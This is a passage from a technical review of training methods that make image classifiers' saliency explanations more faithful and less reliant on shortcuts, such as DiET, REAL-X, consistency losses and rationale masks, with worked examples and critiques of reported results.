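In real images, the core feature and the shortcut may both fall in the half of the pixels that stays visible, and then the KL term favours neither. The gradients may also fail to find the shortcut. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, added a faint patch of noise to the X-rays of one class and trained a network that relied on it completely; its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when they moved the patch to the other class. They then took the most salient pixels of the network's input-gradient maps, as many as the patch contained, and found that these overlapped the patch with an IoU of only 0.017. If part of such a patch fell among the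 masked pixels, saliency guided training would penalise the network for using it. But a patch can miss the top of the ranking and still be in the upper half, which stays visible.

### Evidence from data with shortcuts

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022), which does the opposite by masking the most salient pixels, gives some indirect support for the illustration. It trains a network normally, then uses a variant of Grad-CAM to score the pixels in each training image and masks those that score more than two standard deviations above the image's average. It then fine-tunes the network on the masked images for one pass through the data, so the network has to find other evidence for the label.

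The method was tested on photographs of faces, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men, so a network could use gender as a shortcut. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training. On a corrected version of Waterbirds, in which backgrounds usually but not always match the type of bird, this lowest group accuracy rose from 80.8% to 86.4%. In a test on digits with a blue square as the shortcut, hiding salient pixels worked much better than hiding randomly chosen areas.

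These results suggest that the most salient pixels often contain the shortcut, and that a network relies on the shortcut less after training without those pixels. Saliency guided training always leaves them visible, but that doesn't prove that it increases reliance on shortcuts. MaskTune could also push a network towards a shortcut by hiding the core feature, if the network already relies on that feature.

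Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022) come closest to a direct test, using chest X-rays, in *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*. They distinguish irrelevant features, which they expect saliency guided training to filter out, from shortcuts, which they expect adversarial training to eliminate. Adversarial training shows the network images with small changes computed to increase its loss. Their method combines both kinds of training by masking the 10% of pixels with the lowest gradients, adding an adversarial change to the masked image, and penalising the KL divergence between the network's outputs for the resulting image and for the original.

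They trained networks to detect COVID-19 using 6,334 X-rays, holding some back for an internal test, and ran an external test on images from other sources. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.82 on the internal test and 0.75 on the external one. With the combined method it was 0.80 and 0.82, and with adversarial training alone it was 0.76 and 0.81. Saliency guided training alone averaged 0.79 over the two tests and did no worse on the external test than on the internal one, so its external AUC must have been at least about 0.79.

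That last result counts against the illustration, since a network that had learned to rely more on shortcuts should have done worse on images from elsewhere. But masking 10% of an X-ray may remove little besides empty background, so the core feature may never have been hidden. The external test was also easier, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because its negative images came from healthy people, while those in the internal test could show other lung diseases. The scores are also noisy, since changing the masked share between 5% and 20% moved the combined method's external AUC between 0.78 and 0.82 with no clear trend.

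The heatmaps suggest the opposite. In the examples that Li and colleagues show, the ordinary network's heatmaps highlight tags at the edge of the X-ray. Li and colleagues write that saliency guided training "still can not eliminate the shortcut features". Heatmaps from the combined method mostly highlight the areas that radiologists had marked. A few chosen examples are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that masking low-gradient pixels leaves a strong shortcut in place.

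Adversarial training may also fail to remove shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained networks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did. They argue that if a network used only core features, an attacker would concentrate a limited perturbation entirely on those features. If the network also uses spurious features, the attacker has to divide the perturbation between the two.

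This argument is weaker for the kind of attack that Li and colleagues used, which limits the change to each pixel rather than the total change. Such an attacker can alter the spurious features without altering the core ones any less. In the linear model that Moayeri and colleagues analysed, adversarial training with this kind of attack increased reliance on spurious features only when those features had a larger scale than the core ones.

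Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that the same kind of attack can even reduce reliance on a spurious feature. In their analysis and synthetic-data experiments, this happened under a wide range of conditions when the spurious feature was moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation was very strong, it happened only if the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one. X-rays with hospital markers probably don't meet that condition, because the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital was almost never wrong, while pneumonia is much harder to detect.

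## Retraining a classifier to withstand the erasure of irrelevant pixels

Bhalla and colleagues think a key reason saliency maps highlight the wrong pixels is that networks react to erasure itself, even when the erased pixels were irrelevant. Their example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. The sky shouldn't matter to it, but its prediction may change drastically if someone paints the sky grey. A generative model could fill in realistic sky instead, but it might have its own biases. Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), retrains the classifier until painting over the sky makes almost no difference, while searching for the smallest set of pixels that keeps its prediction the same.

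### Signal and distractor

Bhalla and colleagues divide each image with a mask that keeps some pixels and erases the rest. The kept pixels are the signal, and the erased ones are the distractor, if the mask meets three conditions:

1. The kept pixels predict the label as well as the whole image does: p(label | kept pixels) = p(label | image).
2. The erased pixels carry no information about the label: p(label | erased pixels) = p(label).
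3. No smaller mask meets the first two conditions.

Under this definition, a background that correlates with the label counts as signal. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, if the camels in a dataset usually stand on sand and the cows on grass, the sand and grass are part of the signal. A hospital token on an X-ray is also signal if it predicts the disease. DiET is therefore meant to reveal shortcuts, and its training does nothing to reduce the network's use of them.

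### The smallest mask that keeps the prediction

DiET's explanation of a prediction is also a mask, but its definition depends on the network instead of the data. Let m be 1 for each kept pixel and 0 for each erased one, and let q be the filler that replaces the erased pixels. The masked image is

x̃ = m × x + (1 − m) × q

The explanation is the smallest mask for which the network's output stays nearly the same:

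average over q of ‖ f(x̃) − f(x) ‖₁ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If "Fish" falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and "Dog" rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the sum is 0.2. In the experiments, the filler is a single flat colour, drawn at random during training from around the dataset's average colour.

The size of the mask depends on the filler. If greying out the sky changes the network's prediction, the mask has to keep the sky, which then looks important. One could search for a filler that disrupts a given network less, but a fragile network may have no good filler. Bhalla and colleagues instead choose the filler first and retrain the network to tolerate it.

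### Alternating between masks and network

The training uses two losses:

mask loss = size of m + λ₁ × ‖ f(x) − f(x̃) ‖₁

network loss = ‖ f(x) − f(x̃) ‖₁ + λ₂ × ‖ f₀(x) − f(x) ‖₁

Here f₀ is the original network and f is the network being trained, which starts as a copy of f₀. Bhalla and colleagues set both weights to 1. The first term of the network loss penalizes differences between f's outputs on the masked and full images. The second penalizes differences between f's and f₀'s outputs on the full image.

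Neither loss uses the correct label, so the images don't need labels. In a test on digits, Bhalla and colleagues retrained a network on only 1,500 unlabelled images that the original network had not trained on. With 90% of the pixels masked, the retrained network scored 0.962, compared with 0.977 after retraining on the full training set.

The procedure starts with masks that keep every pixel, then repeats three steps:

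1. Hold the network fixed and adjust each image's mask to reduce the mask loss: m ← m − η ∇ₘ(mask loss).
2. Round every mask value to 0 or 1, erasing a larger share of the image in each round.
3. Hold the masks fixed and adjust the network's weights θ to reduce the network loss: θ ← θ − η ∇_θ(network loss).

The step size η can differ between the two updates. The published pseudocode adds the gradients instead of subtracting them, which would increase both losses. The sign must be an error, since the text describes minimising the losses.

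Suppose an image has four equal blocks showing a fish, a man, water and sky. The network relies only on the fish, but large grey areas disrupt its predictions. In the table, a mask's size is the share of the image it keeps, and the network is assumed to have two classes.

| Blocks kept | Size | "Fish" before retraining | Mask loss before | "Fish" after retraining | Mask loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
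| All four | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Fish and water | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Fish | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

Before retraining, the mask with the lowest loss keeps the water, although the network doesn't use it. Suppose the rounding step then allows only one block and keeps the fish. The third step trains the network to give the same output from the fish alone. After this training, the fish-only mask has the lowest loss.

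The third step trains the network to predict the label from whichever pixels the rounding step kept. If the man also predicted the label and the mask had kept only him, the same update would have trained the network to predict the label without the fish.

### The theorem and its two conditions

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about networks for which the chosen filler gives smaller masks, on average, than any other filler would. It states that the smallest mask that preserves such a network's output is exactly the signal, provided that two conditions hold:

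- **The network is an optimal predictor.** It outputs the true probability of each label given the image.
- **The signal is non-redundant.** The smallest mask that meets the first condition in the definition of the signal also meets the second.

The first condition is necessary because a network might ignore part of the signal. If it recognises camels only by the sand, a mask can erase the camel without changing the output.

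The second condition fails when a shortcut and the object can each predict the label alone. Suppose a hospital token fills 4 blocks of an X-ray, the diseased part of the lung fills 40, and either is enough to determine the label. The signal is all 44 blocks, because leaving out either would put informative pixels in the distractor. But the token alone preserves the prediction, so the smallest mask omits the lung.

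It may omit the lung even if the network uses it just as much as the token. Suppose the score for pneumonia is

score = 4 × lung + 4 × token

with both features equal to 1 in a sick patient's image and 0 when erased. A logistic function turns the score into a probability of 0.9997. Erasing either feature lowers this to 0.982, so the output changes by about 0.035. If ε is 0.1, either feature is enough, and the smallest mask keeps only the token.

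The retraining step can then make the map accurate by changing the network. If the retrained network has weights of 0 for the lung and 8 for the token, both terms of the network loss are zero on this image, because its output matches the original network's and erasing the lung doesn't change it. But if a sick patient's X-ray has no token, the original network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.982, while the retrained one gives it 0.5. The map would be faithful to the retrained network, which relies more on the shortcut than the original network that someone wanted to understand.

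In the paper's experiments, the retrained networks made the same predictions as the originals on at least 99.5% of unmasked images. This agreement doesn't rule out such a change, because the two networks in this example also agree whenever the token and the lung indicate the same label.

The problem is smaller when the cues are imperfect. Suppose the token and the lung each indicate the correct label 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the two classes are equally common. When the cues agree, an optimal network gives their label a probability of 0.988. With only one cue it gives 0.90, so the output changes by about 0.18, summed over both classes. A mask with ε = 0.1 would have to keep both cues.

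The proof also has a gap, because it uses distractors from other images as an ideal filler and assumes that the combined pictures still look like ordinary images. If the camel is in a different place in each photograph, another photograph's distractor has a camel-shaped hole, which could end up in the combined picture.

### Finding a planted patch

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on the patched X-rays from the previous section. Every "normal" image had the patch in a random position, and the pneumonia images had no patch. The researchers treated the patch as the signal and the rest of the X-ray as the distractor.

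These data don't meet the theorem's second condition. The lungs still show whether the patient has pneumonia, so the rest of the X-ray is informative and can't be the distractor under the paper's definition. Bhalla and colleagues justify their choice by showing that the network relied entirely on the patch, but the definition concerns the data, not the network. The experiment therefore doesn't test the theorem, though it is a good test of model faithfulness because the researchers knew what the network used.

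Each image in the second dataset, Hard MNIST, contains a large handwritten digit in a random position on a coloured background, along with irrelevant smaller digits and patches of noise. The label is the large digit.

For each image, they selected as many top-scoring pixels as the correct region contains and computed the IoU between the selected pixels and that region. The table also gives results for networks trained with an extra term that made their input gradients point to an arbitrary area in the top left corner. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and FullGrad combines gradient information from all layers of the network.

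| Method | X-rays | Hard MNIST | X-rays, false gradients | Hard MNIST, false gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.821 | 0.461 | 0.631 | 0.454 |
| FullGrad | 0.528 | 0.389 | 0.004 | 0.333 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.000 | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.045 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.158 |
| Input gradient | 0.017 | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

Because the two regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.821 means that DiET found about 90% of the patch, while FullGrad's 0.528 means about 69%. Bhalla and colleagues say Grad-CAM failed because it tends to highlight the centre of the image. The method's coarse grid probably also made a small patch harder to locate. DiET had an advantage because its masks consist of blocks, which suit a compact patch better than the scattered pixels of a gradient map. Averaging the gradient maps over blocks of the same size would have made the comparison fairer.

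The X-ray result is strong evidence that DiET can find a shortcut that other maps miss, but it doesn't support the explanation that fragile networks cause bad maps. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced everything except the correct region, the original X-ray network's output changed by only 0.0032 out of a maximum of 2. The network could already withstand this erasure, so the gradient-based maps probably missed the patch for some other reason. The mask search might have found the patch without retraining, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The original Hard MNIST network was more sensitive to erasure, and retraining reduced the change in output from 0.107 to 0.027.

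DiET's lead was smaller on Hard MNIST. B-cos networks, which have explanations built into their architecture, scored 0.465, about the same as DiET. Thin strokes are hard to trace with blocks. A network may also need only part of a digit to recognise it, in which case the smallest sufficient mask would omit some strokes and score lower.

With false gradients, DiET's score hardly changed on Hard MNIST but fell from 0.821 to 0.631 on the X-rays. This was still far above the scores of the other methods, which found almost nothing there. DiET uses gradients to adjust its masks, but it also checks the network's outputs when pixels are removed, which false gradients don't change. Retraining may also have removed some of the manipulation, because the network loss trains the network to match the original's outputs and not its gradients. If so, DiET had an easier network to explain than the other methods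 did.

### Hair colour and glasses

The third dataset contains face photographs from CelebA, which the network sorts by hair colour into dark, blond and grey. Bhalla and colleagues chose the images so that glasses were correlated with dark hair. In the examples they show, every method except the plain input gradient highlighted the glasses. For blond people, DiET also highlighted the hair, while the other methods mostly highlighted the eyes. For grey-haired people, it highlighted the hair, wrinkles and bow ties.

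Wrinkles and bow ties are plausible shortcuts, since people with grey hair tend to be older and the photographs are of celebrities. DiET could therefore help someone discover a shortcut they hadn't thought of. But these are only a few examples, the shortcuts the classifier actually used are unknown, and Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether removing a bow tie changed the prediction.

The retrained network's accuracy was 0.967 with the 60% of pixels that DiET ranked lowest erased, 0.826 with a random 60% erased, and 0.392 with the highest-ranked 60% erased. The last figure is not much better than guessing among three equally common classes. It is also the most informative, because DiET doesn't train the network to withstand the loss of high-ranked pixels.

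The results show only that the retrained network makes little use of pixels outside the marked regions, but Bhalla and colleagues conclude that those pixels contain no information about the label. They acknowledge elsewhere that a different network might learn a spurious correlation that DiET did not find in this one.

### Masks that carry the answer in their shape

DiET's masks and network adapt to each other during training. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can go wrong in an older family of methods that trains two networks together. A selector chooses a few pixels from each image, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. Because the selector receives the whole image, it can infer the label and encode it in the positions of the pixels it chooses.

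Jethani and colleagues trained one such method, L2X, to choose a single pixel from each MNIST digit. The predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, although one pixel can't contain that much information. To confirm this, they trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on digits in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being erased. EVAL-X learns what the visible pixels indicate but can't learn the selector's code. Given the pixels that L2X chose, it was right only 11.4% of the time, about as often as guessing.

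Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor in the same way, on random masks that don't depend on the selector. On MNIST, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8%, and EVAL-X reached 86.7% with the pixels REAL-X chose. For INVASE, another method that trains the selector and predictor together, the figures were 93.1% and 50.3%. Two radiologists also ranked four methods by the pixels each chose for recognising an enlarged heart in 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, where 1 is best. The radiologists' ranking measures plausibility, while the EVAL-X test does not depend on human judgement.

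Some tests of faithfulness can't detect such a code. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) say that a mask encodes the label if the choice of pixels reveals more about the label than the values of those pixels do. They prove that remove-and-retrain can give such a mask its best possible score.

DiET could develop a code too, because its losses reward the network for giving the same output on the masked image, however it arrives at that output. If the masks for fish were wide, the network could learn to associate wide masks with fish, and the next round of masks could exploit that. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026) argue that a predictor can easily learn to read a pattern of fixed replacement values. They instead replace each feature with a random value from that feature's own distribution, which is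 much harder to recognise. DiET varies the colour at random, but it fills the whole erased area with a single colour, so the outline of each mask is still easy to see.

Training without labels offers only partial protection. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that if a method doesn't use the true label, its explanations can't, on average, predict that label better than the whole image does. But a code would only need to convey the network's own prediction, which DiET's masks could still do.

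DiET's masks are probably not mostly code. DiET optimises each mask separately, so it has no selector network that could learn one code for all images. On the X-rays, its masks covered the patch, although a code could have used any pixels. Bhalla and colleagues also tested DiET's rankings on the original networks, which had never trained on masked images and so could not have learned a code. Accuracy generally held up better than with the gradient-based rankings. A weaker code could have gone unnoticed, especially in the CelebA photographs, where nobody knows the correct mask.

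The pneumonia images show that a mask can reveal the label even when the explanation is correct. They have no patch, which is how the network recognises them. If the network also classifies a plain grey picture as pneumonia, the smallest mask that preserves the prediction is empty. An empty mask would then always mean pneumonia, so it encodes the label under Puli and colleagues' definition. It would still describe this network correctly, but a person looking at it would learn very little.

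Explanations are harder to get right when one feature determines which others matter. Puli and colleagues describe images in which the colour of the left half determines whether the upper or lower picture on the right gives the label. A mask that keeps only the lower picture thereby reveals the colour, so the network doesn't need to see it and the explanation leaves it out. In synthetic data with such a feature, Jethani and colleagues found that methods that train the selector and predictor together selected it for only 24–62% of inputs, while REAL-X selected it for all of them. None of the three datasets in the DiET paper was designed to test this.

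Training on random masks would protect DiET from these problems, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that it lowers accuracy because the network must handle a huge number of possible masks. In their comparison on Hard MNIST, erasing the distractor changed the output of a network trained on random masks by 0.167, compared with 0.027 for DiET. They prefer to train the network only on the best mask for each image, which makes it more accurate on those masks but also lets it learn their shapes.

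Researchers still train masks and classifiers together. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) use one network to generate masks and another to classify both the masked and the full images. They fill the erased areas with noise that matches the image's average brightness and contrast. The objection applies more directly to their method than to DiET, because their method has a selector network and trains the classifier to predict the correct labels from masked images. To check either method for a code, a researcher could train a separate network on randomly masked images and test whether it can classify images from the pixels the method keeps.

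## Requiring the same evidence across transformed copies of an image

DiET compares a network's outputs for an image and a masked copy, while another family of methods compares the explanations for an image and a transformed copy. If a network recognises a fish by its head, it should still do so in a flipped copy of the photograph, and the saliency map should flip too.

Let t be a transformation such as a horizontal flip. The requirement, called equivariance, is

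map(t(x)) = t(map(x))

The left side is the map of the flipped image, and the right side is the flipped map of the original. As a training objective it becomes

total loss = classification loss + λ × difference( map(t(x)), t(map(x)) )

This resembles the Debiased-CAM loss, except that the target is the network's own map instead of a reference network's.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) scores the match between the target map and the actual map by cosine similarity, averaged over many transformations. A score of 1 is a perfect match. If the flipped target has 0.8 on the fish and zeros elsewhere, while the actual map has 0.2 on the fish and 0.6 on the man, the similarity for that flip is 0.32.

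This score applies only to networks whose predictions stay the same under the transformation. Mirroring a chest X-ray should change the answer of a network that detects a heart on the wrong side of the chest, so the saliency maps for the original and mirrored images need not match.

An equivariant saliency map also doesn't prove that training changed the network. *DAVE* (2026) filters out the parts of a vision transformer's map that don't follow small transformations of the image. This makes the map more equivariant without changing the network.

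### Comparing the Grad-CAM maps of paired images

Pillai and Pirsiavash (2021), in *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations*, trained networks on composites instead of flipped images. They put a training image in one cell of a 2 by 2 grid and filled the other cells with random images from other categories. The composite's Grad-CAM map for the training image's category should match that image's original map in its own cell and be blank in the other three. Their explanation loss sums the absolute differences between this target and the composite's actual map.

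With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share of saliency on the three distractor images fell from 21.5% to 7.4%. The attribution mass inside the boxes around objects rose from 54.8% to 59.4%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

Pillai and Pirsiavash wanted to discourage networks from using shortcuts, such as recognising fish by the hand holding them. A composite can expose this shortcut if a distractor shows a hand, because the map for "Fish" would then highlight that hand. But a shortcut that occurs only in photographs of fish would never appear in a distractor, so the loss could not penalise it there.

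Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, used random rescaling, cropping and flipping instead. This creates a new problem, because a network can satisfy the requirement by spreading its saliency evenly over every image. A uniform map looks the same after a flip. Their loss therefore also compares each map with those of other images:

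loss = −log( exp(s₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) )

Here s₁ is the cosine similarity between the two maps that should match, and the sum covers that pair and the pairings with other images. The constant τ is 0.5. With only one other image, the loss is 0.37 if the matching pair has a similarity of 0.9 and the other pair has 0.5. If all the maps are uniform, both similarities are 1 and the loss is 0.69.

The comparison with other images was essential. Attribution mass was 54.8% with ordinary training and 71.8% with the full method, but only 39.8% when the researchers trained on matching pairs alone.

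These figures come from Grad-CAM maps, which the training targeted. With contrastive top-down attention maps, the mass rose only from 74.8% to 75.5%. The training may therefore have changed the network's Grad-CAM maps much more than the evidence the network uses. In one example, the ordinary network's map for "dogsled" highlighted the sled, while the retrained network's map highlighted a dog.

### Using differences between data sources

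Flips and crops can't imitate the difference between two hospitals or two camera locations. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, used those differences as the training signal in a method called DRE (distributionally robust explanations). No photograph from one location has an exact counterpart at another, so they blend two images that have the same label but come from different sources:

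blended image = w × first image + (1 − w) × second image

The weight w is random and usually close to 0 or 1. The blended image's saliency map should equal the same blend of the two separate maps. For example, suppose w is 0.7, the first map has a value of 1 on a coyote at the left, and the second has a value of 1 on a coyote at the right. The target map then has values of 0.7 at the left and 0.3 at the right. DRE also penalises total saliency to discourage uniform maps.

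Li, Qiao and colleagues tested DRE on wildlife photographs from four camera locations, training on three and testing on the fourth. Averaged over the four splits, DRE raised the insertion score from 0.584 with ordinary training to 0.644, and accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0%. The contrastive method's insertion score was 0.298. On VLCS, which combines four collections of everyday photographs, DRE raised the insertion score from 0.819 to 0.840.

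The target can include parts of the background, such as tree branches, if both original maps highlight them. The networks' higher accuracy at new locations suggests that they relied less on the background, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

Nor is a low consistency loss good evidence by itself. In a test on one of the VLCS collections, this loss was 1.000 for ordinary training, 0.773 for DRE and 0.364 for a version with only the penalty on total saliency. That last version had the lowest accuracy and insertion score of all. Fainter maps leave smaller differences, whatever they highlight. (The paper also gives DRE a loss of 0.229 on what appears to be the same test, so the ordering is uncertain.)

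### Matching maps without matching evidence

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that two Grad-CAM maps can match even when the network uses different evidence for the two images. In the toy grid from the first section, one patch lowered the class score from 2 to 1, but Grad-CAM showed nothing there. Suppose the network doesn't respond to that patch in a flipped copy of the image. The maps still match exactly, but the score rises from 1 to 2 because the network no longer counts the patch as evidence against the class.

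Jiao and colleagues retrained vision transformers with both of the earlier consistency methods, using a gradient-based map called Grad-ECLIP. They measured the evidence with a search that tests which parts of an image sustain the prediction, and found that neither method made it more stable when the image was flipped. Their own method trains the model on the results of that search.

### Storing the order of the evidence

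The search is a version of LIMA, which comes from *Less is More* by Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025). It divides an image into regions and scores each possible selection in three ways:

consistency = probability of the class, given only the selected regions

collaboration = 1 − probability of the class, given everything else

confidence = 1 − C / Σᵢ (exp(outputᵢ) + 1)

A selection has high consistency if it is enough for the prediction, and high collaboration if the rest of the image is not enough. In the third formula, C is the number of classes and outputᵢ is presumably the network's raw output for class i. With two classes, outputs of 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.50. Outputs of 2 and 0 give 0.81, as do outputs of 0 and 2, because the score ignores which class has the higher output.

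Starting from a black image, the search repeatedly adds the region that gives the highest total score. It stops once consistency reaches 0.7, and the program stores the regions in the order they were added. Jiao and colleagues use 16 regions per image and limit each choice to four candidates.

"Submodular" in the name of their loss refers to diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds less to the score when more regions are already selected. If this always held and adding a region never lowered the score, a greedy search would achieve at least 63% of the best possible score for a selection of that size. Neural networks don't reliably behave this way, since two parts of a face may add little to the score separately but a lot together. Both papers therefore treat the search as a heuristic and don't rely on the guarantee.

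Training then requires the network to prefer the corresponding regions, in the same order, in the transformed image. The loss has two parts:

ranking loss = average of ReLU( other region's score − stored region's score + δ )

stopping loss = ReLU( 0.7 − consistency of the stored regions + δ )

The average covers every step and every region still available at that step. The margin δ requires the stored region to win clearly.

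Suppose an image has four regions: a fish's head, its tail, a man and water. The scores below leave out confidence to keep the example short.

| Region | Original, step 1 | Original, step 2 | Flipped, step 1 | Flipped, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | already selected | 0.7 | already selected |
| Tail | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Man | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Water | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

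In the original image, the search selects the head first. The head alone gives "Fish" a probability of 0.5, so the search adds the tail. Together they give 0.8, so the search stops, and the stored order is head, then tail.

In the flipped image, the man scores higher than the head at step 1. With δ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.3. Step 2 is calculated as if the head were already in place. There the man outscores the tail, and the penalty is 1.3 − 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The other three comparisons have no penalty, so the ranking loss is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. If the head and tail now give "Fish" a probability of only 0.6, the stopping loss is 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the total loss is 0.3. Training reduces this loss by making the head and tail count for more in the flipped image and the man for less.

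The method starts from a trained network and applies the new loss only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently. The selected regions must also cover a small enough part of the image, because regions that cover most of it barely narrow down where the evidence is.

### What happened to the explanations

Jiao and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with two sizes of vision transformer.

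| Measure | ViT-B/16: before / after | ViT-L/16: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Stability (higher is better) | 0.14 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.23 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.450 / 0.684 | 0.431 / 0.549 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.136 / 0.052 | 0.140 / 0.021 |

For ViT-B/16, insertion rose by 52.1% and deletion fell by 62.2%, while accuracy dropped by 0.28 percentage points.

Stability is the IoU between the regions the search selects before and after a flip, once they are aligned. If the two regions together cover more than two thirds of the image, the program multiplies the IoU by the share of the image they leave uncovered. This penalty makes the improvement in stability hard to interpret, because the selected area also shrank, from 55% of the image to 31% in one of the paper's tables.

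Smaller selections could raise stability even if their positions were random. Two random selections that each cover 55% of an image would share about 30% of it and together cover about 80%. Their IoU would be 0.38, and the penalty would reduce it to 0.08. Two random selections of 31% would have an IoU of 0.18, but no penalty would apply. Real selections aren't random, so this estimate is rough, but much of the rise from 0.14 to 0.27 could come from the smaller area.

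All three measures also use the same kind of search as the training. Insertion, for example, tracks consistency as the search adds regions, and the stopping loss directly trains the network to reach high consistency with few regions. The higher score shows that the retrained network needs less of the image, but not that its explanations would improve as much on an independent test.

Grad-ECLIP provides a partial check, but only of plausibility. For ViT-B/16, the share of evidence inside object boxes rose from 0.55 to 0.68 when measured with the search, but only from 0.740 to 0.750 when measured with Grad-ECLIP. For ViT-L/16, the share measured with Grad-ECLIP rose more, from 0.448 to 0.505, but the earlier contrastive method reached about the same share (0.506).

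The results for the separate scores are also puzzling. Training with confidence alone raised stability from the original network's 0.14 to 0.25, while training with consistency alone lowered it to 0.09. Consistency measures whether the regions support the class, so one would expect it to contribute the most to stability.

### A watermark that moves with the image

Suppose a photograph has a watermark, and the network gives "Fish" a probability of 0.9 from the watermark alone. The search selects the watermark and stops after one step. The network is correct and confident, and the watermark is small, so the image easily passes the filter. When the image is flipped, the watermark moves with it. If the network selects it again by a clear margin, both parts of the loss are zero.

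As with Debiased-CAM, the loss could even strengthen the shortcut. If mirrored writing is harder to recognise and the network relies more on the fish in the flipped copy, training would make it rely more on the watermark again.

ImageNet, which supplies the training images for most of these methods, contains watermarks. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 ImageNet-trained networks by adding random character strings to 998 photographs. Chinese characters raised the scores of classes unrelated to writing, including "carton", "broom" and "apron". In one network, up to 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to them. Bykov and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that adding transparent Chinese watermarks to test images lowered performance by 10.6% on average.

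Adding a watermark reveals the problem because it separates the watermark from the objects that usually accompany it. Flipping an image doesn't reveal it, because the watermark and the objects stay together. The table shows how the same reasoning applies to other changes.

| Change | Effect on the watermark | Does it expose the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip, rotate or rescale the whole image | Moves with the object | No |
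| Blur or recolour the whole image | Changes along with the object | Only if the watermark suffers more |
| Crop the image | May fall outside the picture | Yes, if it does and the object remains |
| Paint over the watermark | Disappears | Yes, unless the object is enough by itself |
| Paste it onto an image of another class | Appears with the wrong object | Yes, if it can outweigh the object |

The last change is especially informative because it makes the watermark and the object indicate different labels. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) applies it to chest X-rays, stamping the symbol for a disease onto images of patients without that disease. A network that relies on the symbol should do very badly on these images.

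Swapping backgrounds does the same for shortcuts based on the background. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports tests on UrbanCars, a set of images in which a car's type usually matches both the background and a second object. An ordinary network was right 98.5% of the time when these matches were as common as in training, but swapping the background changed 22.9% of its predictions, and swapping the second object changed 18.0%.

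These tests don't need maps, but whoever designs them has to know or guess which part of the image to change. A random crop may remove a watermark, and photographs from another source may lack it, which gives DRE a better chance than a flip does.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, supply the missing information with a box that someone has drawn around the object. They use a similar search and compare the first region it selects with the box. If the region lies outside the box, training lowers the sum of its consistency and collaboration scores. Suppose "Fish" has a probability of 0.9 given only the watermark and 0.3 given everything else. The penalty is then 0.9 + (1 − 0.3) = 1.6, whereas the flipping method's loss could be zero. Chen, Sun and colleagues also checked their image classifiers with RISE and gradient-based maps, which the training had not used, and agreement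 with the boxes improved in most cases. They caution that this agreement doesn't prove that a network relies on what is inside the box.

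## Training with marks that show where the spurious features are

A box around the object, like the one Chen, Sun and colleagues use, is a simple rationale mask. With a mask, training can penalise the use of a watermark even if every image of a class contains one. But someone has to provide the mask, and any error in it carries over into the training.

### Penalising gradients in marked pixels

The method that Ross and colleagues call "right for the right reasons" has this loss:

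total loss = cross-entropy + λ Σₙ Σᵢ ( Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₖ )² + weight penalty

Here xₙᵢ is pixel i of image n, and pₖ is the probability of class k. Aₙᵢ is 1 if the mask marks the pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The weight penalty is the standard penalty on large weights. If an image has no mask, all its A values are 0 and so is its middle term, so a training set can mix marked and unmarked images.

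The logarithm stops the penalty from fading when the network is confident. With two classes, the quantity in brackets is (1 − 2p) times the slope of the class score. At p = 0.99, its size is 98% of the slope, while the gradient of the probability would be about 1% of it.

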